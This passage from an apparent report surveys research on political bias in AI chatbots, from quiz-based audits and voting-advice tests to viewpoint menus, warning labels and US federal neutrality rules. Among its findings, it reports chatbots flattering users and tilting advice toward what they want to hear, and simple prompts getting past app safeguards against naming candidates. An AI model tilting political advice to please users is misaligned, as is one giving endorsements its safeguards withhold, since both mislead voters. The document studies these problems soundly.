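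The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Forum AI also found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections and in nearly 52% of Grok's. Grok is sold as "truth-seeking", and its error rate undermines that label more than any measure of its politics does.

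### Quizzes that force a choice

Many earlier studies tested chatbots with political quizzes written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test of seven chatbots on two such quizzes. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and scores economic and social views separately. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Brookings asked each question three times, in a new chat each time, and used the most frequent reply. If a chatbot would not choose an answer, the testers told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

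Arya's answers matched its label on these tests. It was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both dimensions of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classified it as a "faith and flag conservative". It rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70, whereas nearly every other chatbot gave each party 50 or did not answer.

The results may conflict because Gab changed Arya in the months between this test and the Post's, or because the tests used different formats. Choosing "strongly agree" from a list is much simpler than composing an argument, and training that makes a model pick conservative options may not make it argue conservatively. Arya also changed its answers between tries on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options into phrases such as "agreeStrongly".

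Truth Social's search tool showed the opposite mismatch. Every reply drew on the same handful of conservative outlets, yet the tool scored on the liberal side of both Political Compass dimensions and was classed as "outsider left" by Pew's quiz. Many of the sources had little to do with the question. When Brookings asked about public funding for broadcasters, only one of the cited articles was about public broadcasting, and another was about the Chinese Communist Party. Irrelevant sources probably can't influence an answer much, but a user who judged the tool by its list of sources would still expect more conservative replies than it gave.

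Grok scored clearly further right on the Political Compass than it had in Rozado's 2024 tests, but its answers to Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". xAI could cite the first result to reassure conservatives and the second to reassure liberals.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) objects that people don't normally make chatbots choose from fixed replies. He therefore combined the quizzes with three other methods. He compared the models' wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, examined the models' policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about politicians of each party. All four methods put most chatbots on the left, so the lean isn't just a product of the quizzes. Quizzes also can't score a refusal, so they reveal least about the chatbots that refuse most often. In the Brookings test, Gemini consistently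 refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused often.

A quiz also reflects its makers' assumptions about how political views are organized. Danish researchers dealt with this by using statements from Danish candidate tests, which match voters with parliamentary candidates. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how they placed the statements on two political dimensions and asked models from several companies to take positions. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

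### The app and the programming interface

Testers often use software to question a model through its application programming interface (API) instead of the consumer app. This is quick and cheap, but the app can behave differently because it may have extra instructions, search tools and safeguards.

The research studio Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 before the 2026 midterms. Its leader, the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, used the APIs to ask them whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* quotes the end of the prompt: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. In the apps, ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question.

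A forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. A model that scored the Democrat at 51 out of 100 and the Republican at 49 in every race would name the Democrat every time, as a devoted partisan would. The 97% shows that GPT's preference is consistent, but not that it is strong.

Parikh also repeated 30 races with web search off, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 races, chose a Republican in one and refused to choose in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is mostly in its weights, the numbers set in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. With search on, Grok had searched more often than GPT for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and GPT had searched more often for their positions on healthcare and abortion. Grok cited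 a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

Even through the API, each of Parikh's requests to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. This hidden text could have contained instructions about how to search.

OpenAI objected that a test demanding a recommendation through the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to reading the 97% as ChatGPT's voting advice, but a weaker defence of the underlying model, because Parikh reported that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same choices. A preference for certain issues could also affect answers to broader questions, where safeguards against endorsements would not apply.

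An October 2026 study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three on questions about how to vote. Anthropic made a similar objection to this study, telling NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the API (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. This finding and Parikh's could both be right about the size of the gap, since Parikh's concerns endorsements, which companies guard against more closely than errors about voting.

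### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Researchers at Princeton University avoided the problem by testing the product itself. In a pre-election audit with 160 users, described on the CITP Blog, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's own ChatGPT account. Participants could read every answer and hide personal details before sharing it. The extension asked each question twice under each memory setting to show how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the setting stays the same. Only a difference larger than that variation counts as an effect of memory.

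The effect of ChatGPT's memory, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, is small compared with the slant its answers already had. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) found that the average answer across all the questions was 0.71 points from neutral. On a repeated set of news questions, the average was 0.93 points towards the Democratic side. Someone worried about partisan answers therefore has more reason to look at ChatGPT's default than at its memory.

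These scores came from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, so one of the two judges was made by the company whose product was being tested. If both judges shared a slant, answers with that slant would look neutral in the scores. An answer about the news can also favour one party only because that week's events did.

Princeton researchers repeated the audit with 167 users from the same five states about a week after the election, changing questions to the past tense where that made sense. Participants asked whom they should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the vote. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. Memory made no difference, since 17 of these answers were given with it on and 17 with it off.

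The sources changed as well. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused the new recommendations. Either way, how readily ChatGPT endorsed candidates depended on circumstances that a label such as "objective" doesn't describe, and testing only in October would not have revealed this.

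The pull towards the user's own party was weaker in the second audit, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Overall, ChatGPT's answers were slightly closer to neutral than before. That average did not show the shift towards naming candidates, which affected only one kind of answer.

### How close the default is to each persona

In their study of custom instructions and memory, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also asked ChatGPT the same questions with no political input. They used Jaccard similarity to compare these answers with those for the Republican and Democratic personas. This measure is the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers each use 100 distinct words and share 50 of them, their similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33.

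On average, the answers with no political input were more similar to those of the Democratic personas than to those of the Republican ones. The similarity was 0.32 for the Democratic persona that used custom instructions and 0.31 for the one that used memory, compared with 0.26 and 0.25 for the Republican personas. The gap was much wider when the question asked for recommendations. For a question about three ways to improve America, the Democratic figures were 0.37 and 0.36, and the Republican figures were 0.22 and 0.16. For a question about the effects of climate change, all four figures were between 0.34 and 0.40.

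Word overlap is a crude measure of political similarity. The two Republican personas expressed the same four opinions, but the answers for them resembled each other less (0.23) than either set resembled the answers with no political input. The similarity scores are consistent with other evidence that the default leans left, but they are not enough to establish it on their own.

When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT how to improve the world, it responded to the Republican custom instructions with advice about church programmes and secure borders. The persona's four statements covered guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but none mentioned religion or immigration. ChatGPT seems to have filled in the rest of a party's platform, which would suit a typical Republican but not a gun owner who favours open immigration. A lens with a one-word label would lead an assistant to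 make similar guesses.

ChatGPT's memory also worked differently for the two personas. It stored the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes after one message. It did not store the Republican persona's opposition after 20, and ChatGPT answered with counterarguments until the researchers explicitly told it to remember. Timing may explain part of this, because ChatGPT did not store support for gun rights after 11 messages, then stored it immediately after a conversation about abortion. If the pattern held up, though, conservatives would find it harder than liberals to personalise ChatGPT.

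### Slant in wording and framing

Most of these tests check for opinions or endorsements, but an answer can favour a side without either. "The plan is popular but expensive" and "the plan is expensive but popular" contain the same facts and leave different impressions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias and lists 38 techniques, such as quoting only the most embarrassing people on one side, or leaving out the background that explains a group's behaviour. Each may be defensible in a single answer, but a model's answers are slanted if it uses these techniques for one side and not the other.

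Phan and colleagues therefore compare answers in pairs. They use 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Obama and Reagan, and ask the model to argue for and against each topic. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack", offered a shorter critique, and blamed governments, extremists and particular interpretations. Someone who saw only one of these replies might find it reasonable.

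An AI judge gives each model two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the framing is equally kind or harsh across a pair, and helpfulness consistency measures whether the model gives a full, direct answer each time. A model that hedged everything would score well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that wrote whatever propaganda the user requested would do the reverse.

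Consistency training rewards a model for doing well on both. For prompts about framing, the reward has the form

r = r_bias(b) × r_help(h).

Here *b* is a second AI judge's rating of the answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and r_bias is highest at 3. The judge also rates how helpful the answer is, *h*, and r_help rises with that rating. Because the two parts multiply, an answer with no helpfulness earns nothing, however balanced its tone, and the model can't win by refusing everything. Separate prompts reward helpfulness alone. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts in total:

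| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The test's prompts are quite different from those in training, so it's less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on the same test, while Anthropic had reported 96% for the earlier Grok 4. The comparison isn't exact because Anthropic used a system prompt for Grok 4, but a company can't rely on an earlier model's score to support the label on a newer one.

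Instructions alone achieved less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the system prompt Anthropic published to promote even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell at about the same rate. The prompt apparently made Claude more cautious with everyone.

For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the training defined the centre, a rating of 3, as halfway between them. If Gemini's right-wing answers were milder than its left-wing ones, the trained model would learn a midpoint that leaned left. Phan and colleagues checked the quality of these answers, but they acknowledge that they have no human-written or human-labelled answers for comparison. They used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final scores, and report that other judges rank the models in the same order.

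Matched topics may also deserve different treatment, which is a problem for Anthropic's paired requests too. An honest critic could find more fault with Obama's record than with Reagan's, or the reverse. The method works better for groups of people and broad ideals than for policies with measurable results. It also covers only single replies on topics from American and Western politics.

### What a test of a labelled lens would need

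A perspective setting changes what a test has to measure. A test of a conservative lens has to show whether conservatives recognise its answers as conservative and whether those answers are still true, since nobody should expect the lens to be neutral.

Testers would first put the same questions to every lens and to the default. Five lenses and a default, each given 40 questions three times, would produce 720 answers. Testers should use the product itself rather than its API, because Convovo's results show how much the two can differ. They should also include questions with no political content, to check whether a "libertarian" lens changes a recipe or medical advice.

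New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times in 2025. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers. Grok's public promise of "political neutrality" and truth-seeking therefore applied to several versions that answered quite differently within about two months.

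Tests of voting advice offer partial evidence of how assistants handle opposed settings. The civil liberties group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini profiles of voters whose beliefs matched either Fidesz or Tisza, two rival Hungarian parties. Gemini explicitly recommended Fidesz to the Fidesz profile but gave the Tisza profile only an analysis. Each reply might suit its user, so the unequal treatment is visible only when the two are compared. In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall ran 36,300 trials with invented voters in an election with eleven parties. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that changing a voter's position on one policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points. If models weigh a lens's instructions in the same way, one sentence about immigration could outweigh the rest of a "conservative" lens.

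People from each side would then rate the answers without seeing the labels. Conservatives would say whether the conservative lens represents their view fairly, and liberals would judge the liberal lens. Both groups would also guess which lens had produced each answer. If conservatives thought the conservative lens sounded like a liberal's caricature of them, the label would fail the test, even if an AI judge placed the answers far to the right. Asking only one side would not be enough, although the sides sometimes agree. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in the models' answers. Such ratings could be collected with the method from Stray and colleagues' approval study, but that study tested defaults and specially written answers, not a menu of lenses.

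The last check is whether the facts stay the same across lenses. Testers could list every factual claim in the answers and look for contradictions. They would also need to ask direct questions, because an answer can avoid contradiction by leaving a fact out. An assistant using a left lens might never bring up lost jobs, but it should still give the Congressional Budget Office's estimate when a user asks how many jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate. An assistant using a right lens should likewise give the office's estimate when asked how many people that wage would lift out of poverty. Testers would report omissions rather than count them as errors, because leaving some facts out is part of how a lens works.

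In June 2025, Grok's answer was that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. In July, after xAI prompted it to give "politically incorrect" answers, its answer was that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. The first claim is about deaths and the second is about the number of incidents, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A fact-checker who looked only for contradictions would pass both. Asking Grok about both deaths and incidents under each prompt would show whether its factual claims had changed or only which facts it included.

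None of these audits combines all three parts. The Times asked the same questions as the prompt changed, but it compared a company's successive defaults rather than labelled options that users could choose between. Forum AI checked facts but did not compare lenses. Hall's app would be convenient for the full test because its five personas differ only in their prompts and it already has a "neutral" answer to compare them with.

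## Whether users should choose the viewpoint, and what labels do to them

Andrew Hall built his menu of five personas to illustrate an argument. In his Free Systems essay, he imagines a user who reads ChatGPT's summary of the debate over gender-affirming care for minors, then asks what they personally should think. The assistant could look through the user's history, notice a passion for trans inclusion and quietly make the case the user will like. It could insist on staying neutral, but Hall expects this to fail because refusals are unhelpful and unpopular. Or it could offer a menu of viewpoints. His argument for the menu has three premises and a conclusion:

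1. Advice on a political question needs a value judgement.
2. A judgement that users can't see is worse than one they can.
3. A labelled menu makes the judgement visible.
4. Assistants should therefore offer the menu instead of inferring the user's politics.

The conclusion compares the menu only with guessing. Companies would need neither if one neutral answer satisfied nearly everyone, and some of the best evidence that it could comes from Hall's own research.

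### Whether a neutral answer is enough

The case for letting users choose a viewpoint is strongest when someone asks what to think about an issue such as the minimum wage, but most political requests aren't like that. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or asked for an argument. Zu counts dealings with public agencies as political, and someone translating a tax notice doesn't need a choice of viewpoint. Answers to requests for information can still favor one side by what they leave out.

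Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the slant of the models' ordinary answers. According to Harrison, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. When the researchers then told models to take a neutral stance, the answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and people found them less biased and of higher quality.

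Hall found from the quality ratings that Democrats and Republicans both like neutral answers best. Independents also preferred them, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's own account of the research.

These ratings have a weakness, because the raters also decided which answers counted as slanted. A conservative who agrees with an answer may not see its slant. Stray and colleagues instead set each answer's slant when they had it written, and people in their approval study rated answers from their own side slightly above balanced ones. Americans probably like neutral answers about as much as answers that take their side, so a good default is still a serious alternative to a menu of viewpoints.

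People's choices of chatbot may differ from their ratings. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let participants pick one of two chatbots to check news headlines. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most participants in each group chose the bot that matched their politics (88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives). The study offered no neutral bot, so it doesn't show that people would have turned one down. Hall also cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics even though these chatbots leave them less informed. Outside politics, research reviewed in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) found that users consistently trusted and preferred agreeable chatbots.

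Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to explain why a like-minded assistant might teach less. The assistant in their model has more information than the user and gives weight to both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Suppose it always lowers its estimate of job losses by 200,000 for people who favour a higher minimum wage. A user who knows this can add the 200,000 back. But if it answers "few jobs" whether the true figure is 100,000 or 900,000, the user cannot tell which is true. In the model, sophisticated users filter out the predictable tilt but still learn less, while naive users mistake the tilt for information. A lens label could make some naive users aware of the tilt, but they would still lack the information the answer left out.

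The model is theoretical, and experimental results on learning from AI in general are less gloomy. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found no disadvantage compared with looking things up. Any loss of knowledge would therefore have to come from the slant, not from using a chatbot.

### Whether a visible judgement does less harm

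In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. Some participants got an ordinary version. For the rest, the researchers had told the model to answer as a "radical left U.S. Democrat" or a "radical right U.S. Republican" (wording as reported in GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*).

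Participants gave their views on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after the conversation. They also acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. The biased versions swayed people in both tasks, often against their own party's views. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

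Only about 54% of people who used a biased version recognised the bias, even though the version's instructions were extreme. This supports Hall's worry about judgements that users can't see. But those who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't, which counts against the idea that visibility protects people. The researchers warn that the groups were small and that noticing wasn't randomly assigned, so people who spotted the bias may have differed in other ways.

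DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, avoided the second problem by randomly assigning who received a warning. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three turns to change each person's mind, with instructions to be persuasive and not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, one group saw no message, another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased, and two more read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For one of these last two groups, the message added facts about Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

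On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message, 0.93 among those who read the shorter partisan warning, and 0.86 among those who read the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. The share of people who completely gave up the belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice made no measurable difference. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more, so they weren't ignoring the chatbot.

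This suggests that naming a direction in an honest lens label matters. A conservative who sees "progressive viewpoint" above an answer will probably be more on guard than one who sees "AI can make mistakes". However, many people would choose a lens from their own side, and its label might make them less careful. The experiment didn't test such labels, only warnings about the opposing party.

The experiment also doesn't show that a label helps people separate slanted claims from sound ones. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group and argued for the consensus among economists, so the people who resisted it were resisting expert opinion. If an assistant using a progressive lens correctly said that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves, the label could lead a conservative to reject the claim.

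Political signals had much less effect in He and colleagues' experiments. Users saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, and its citations carried blue badges for left-leaning sources and red ones for right-leaning sources, but the chatbots didn't announce their politics. Most people recognised which way each bot leaned and mostly followed its verdicts anyway. In the first of the two experiments, where everyone used both bots, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot called it true and fell by 0.96 when a bot called it false. A bot's political distance from the user mattered mainly for true headlines that were also far from the user's politics.

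A coloured badge is a weaker signal than a paragraph about bias, and people may accept a judgement about a headline more readily than an attack on their own opinion. Even so, the evidence that visibility protects people is mixed. Hall's second premise is better supported by the idea that people are entitled to know when someone is steering them. US guidance on AI purchasing, which the next section covers, also makes an exception for judgements that users can see.

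### What a menu leaves hidden

A label works only if people remember it. At the end of DiGiuseppe and Robison's survey, between 76% and 80% of participants correctly recalled which bias the message had mentioned, or that it had mentioned none. About a fifth did not, even after one short conversation, so a user who picks a perspective in March and asks about a ballot measure in November would need a reminder of that choice beside the answer.

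The menu also doesn't change the judgements built into the default. If five options carry political names and the sixth is called "neutral", users may conclude that the sixth contains no judgements. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the supposedly neutral model refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political quiz, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals tend to support. The third premise is therefore true of the lenses, but a menu could make the default's slant harder to notice.

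### How much users reveal about their politics

An assistant that guesses a user's politics usually has little evidence. In the largest of Zu's three collections, which contains conversations with public ChatGPT services, users stated a political position in 8.2% of political conversations. Only 3.3% of that collection was political, so users stated a position in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 conversations. They did so in 10.6% of political conversations on a site for comparing models, and in 27.8% of those that people had chosen to share publicly. None of these collections represents all users, and people who share chats are probably more opinionated than most.

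Users reveal more of their political views when politics matters most to them. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of Americans' political conversations in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change outside the United States. An assistant with memory can also collect occasional remarks over months, and might then base its picture of a user on a few angry messages from the week of an election.

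Even a clear statement on one issue is a poor guide to a user's views on others. Among users who took a stance, the correlation between economic and social positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 across the three collections. At the top of that range, one position accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other (0.36 squared). The test by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggested that ChatGPT fills in a user's unstated positions with a party's usual ones. ChatGPT also tended to assume that the invented users in the test were American. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some responded more to a user's stated opinion and others more to an identity label. Two assistants could therefore infer different views for the same user.

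All this supports Hall's preference for asking over guessing. But the weak correlation is also a problem for menus, since people with mixed views may find no option that fits. With a menu, they can at least see the mismatch and go back to the default, whereas they may not notice a wrong guess.

### Objections to the menu

Hall himself asks whether people should want an AI that tells them only what they already believe. The experiment on hidden bias gives this echo-chamber objection some support, because talking to a biased model could move people further in their own party's direction. For example, Republicans who talked to the conservative model became less supportive of liberal topics than Republicans who talked to the neutral one.

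*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a trial of a real menu, and its results are more reassuring. The researchers built a news app that rewrites Associated Press articles to suit the reader. Some participants could choose Liberal or Conservative versions and adjust the tone and complexity. Over ten days, Democrats spent 24% of their time in the Liberal version and Republicans 25% in the Conservative one. The researchers found no effect of customisation on political polarisation or factual knowledge. However, people used the app for only about four minutes a day, and every version covered the same events, whereas an assistant answering open questions might not.

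A menu can also lead people out of an echo chamber if they use it to hear from the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party about environmental policy. Afterwards, their estimates of that party's views were more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards its members rose by 4.3 points out of 100. But the researchers told participants to talk to the other side, whereas menu users would have to choose to. Hall quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that a person who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that, which supports reading answers through two lenses more than it supports choosing one.

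A lens that always gives its party's usual answer might also miss a chance to reduce polarisation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment that gave chatbots a party identity and a stance on an issue, and its title states the result. A conservative lens that sometimes criticised a conservative policy might therefore do more good than a predictable one, although some users would think it was broken.

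An assistant that agrees with people doesn't always push them further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who leaned towards a higher choice ended up 0.113 standard deviations lower after talking to an agreeable assistant than similar people in a control group. The experiment didn't test political lenses, but its result is a reason not to assume that a flattering lens must radicalise its users.

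A more practical objection is that hardly anyone would use the menu, as Altman's doubts about sliders suggest. Chopra and colleagues did find some demand when they told 5,005 people about their news app. Of those told they could customise the articles, 9.6% downloaded it, compared with 6.8% of those offered it without that feature. The version with political options was about as popular as one that could remove opinions instead. However, these people were choosing a news app rather than an AI assistant, and more than nine in ten didn't download it.

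Political conversations are rare, but they can still involve many voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports a survey that estimated that up to 13% of eligible UK voters used conversational AI to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. A menu that only a minority opened could be worth having for them, but it would do little for everyone else. Low use is therefore a stronger reason to improve the default than to abandon the menu.

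Whoever writes the lens may also caricature the viewpoint. The prompt in the synthetic-contact experiment told GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of the other party and gave it no scripted positions. People's estimates of that party's views improved, especially among Democrats, who had started with larger misperceptions. A crude caricature should have made those estimates worse, so a short, modest prompt can evidently produce a recognisable partisan on at least one subject. The instructions to play a "radical right" Republican were quite different, and a company that put them behind a button marked "conservative" would mislead people about conservatives. Because the wording matters so much, users, or at least outside reviewers, should be able to read the prompt.

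The objection that an assistant's facts will change with its political viewpoint has the most direct evidence behind it. He and colleagues studied two fact-checking bots, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Both ran on GPT 5.1 and had instructions to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, but they had different political prompts and news sources. The left bot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with 80% to 86% for the right bot. The gap was smaller on false headlines, where the left bot labelled 90% to 91% correctly and the right bot 85% to 91%. Someone who chose the right bot for its politics would also have received more errors without knowing it.

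Careful design can reduce the problem. Chopra and colleagues told their system not to omit or invent facts, then checked 59,092 rewritten articles against the standard versions. The Liberal articles kept 98.0% of the core facts and the Conservative ones 96.8%, and the numbers quoted in both matched the standard versions almost perfectly. A liberal version might report that inflation was well below its peak and a conservative version that it was still above target, and both would be true. Rewriting a finished article is easier than answering an open question, but the result shows that a political perspective doesn't have to change the facts.

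*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of history subtly shifted readers' opinions even when the summaries were accurate. A political lens can therefore influence people without getting any facts wrong, so keeping the facts the same addresses only the complaint about errors.

### The pull of the middle option

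Even if every lens on a menu is fair, the menu's layout could steer users. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described one way this happens, which he called the compromise effect. An option becomes more popular when it sits between two others. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When another group could also choose a model at about $470, 57% picked the $240 camera and 22% picked the cheapest. People who are unsure can justify the middle choice more easily because it avoids both the highest price and the lowest quality.

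The neutral lens is in the middle of a menu of "progressive", "neutral" and "conservative", but the conservative lens is in the middle if the options are "neutral", "conservative" and "MAGA". If shoppers' tendency to choose the middle option carries over to political lenses, a company could make a lens more popular by adding a more extreme one next to it, without changing the lens's answers. The tendency may not carry over well, because people are usually more attached to their politics than to a mid-priced camera. A committed socialist is unlikely to choose a centrist lens just because it is in the middle of the list.

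Defaults can have a large effect too. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed with it. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. People may keep a default to save effort, or because they take it as a recommendation. Both reasons would apply to an assistant's default, and calling it "neutral" would make it seem more like a recommendation.

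Cameras and organ donation are very different from political lenses, and neither experiment involved AI. The news app built by Chopra and colleagues is a closer test of defaults. In the group with political options, people spent 37% of their time on the default version, called Regular, more than on any other. Regular was also the version without a deliberate slant, so this figure alone can't show whether people liked it or just left it on.

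A second group had the same default, but its menu offered a version called Facts Only instead of the political ones. This group spent 46% of its time in Facts Only and 18% in Regular. Many people were evidently willing to leave a default, and the researchers conclude that demand for less opinionated news is real.

The name "Facts Only" probably helped, since few readers would say they want something other than facts. When other people compared a Regular article with its Facts Only version, without being told which was which, only about 70% identified the less opinionated one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But the writing itself also had an effect. In a control group that received a single version with no label, people who considered the news too opinionated spent more time in the app if they happened to get Facts Only.

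This experiment tested a default against an attractive alternative. It didn't move an option into or out of the middle, so the compromise effect remains untested for political lenses. A direct test would list "neutral" between two political lenses for some users and at the end for others, while keeping the default and the answers the same.

When He and colleagues offered only a left and a right bot, with no middle option, 75.4% of political moderates chose the left one. These moderates may have leaned left on the topics in the headlines, or they may have trusted The Guardian more than Breitbart. A company that inferred its users' politics from such choices would count most of its moderates as left-wing.

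## What US federal purchasing rules mean by ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which sets a standard of neutrality for the AI that federal agencies buy. Agencies may now buy only large language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not apply to the private market. The next section covers a separate Federal Trade Commission proposal about consumers.

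Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

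Whether an agency could buy an assistant with a perspective setting depends on that exception. Each perspective contains ideological judgements that somebody put there on purpose, so without the exception, a company that sold an agency something like Hall's "Libertarian" and "MAGA" personas would be breaking the rule.

### What vendors have to show

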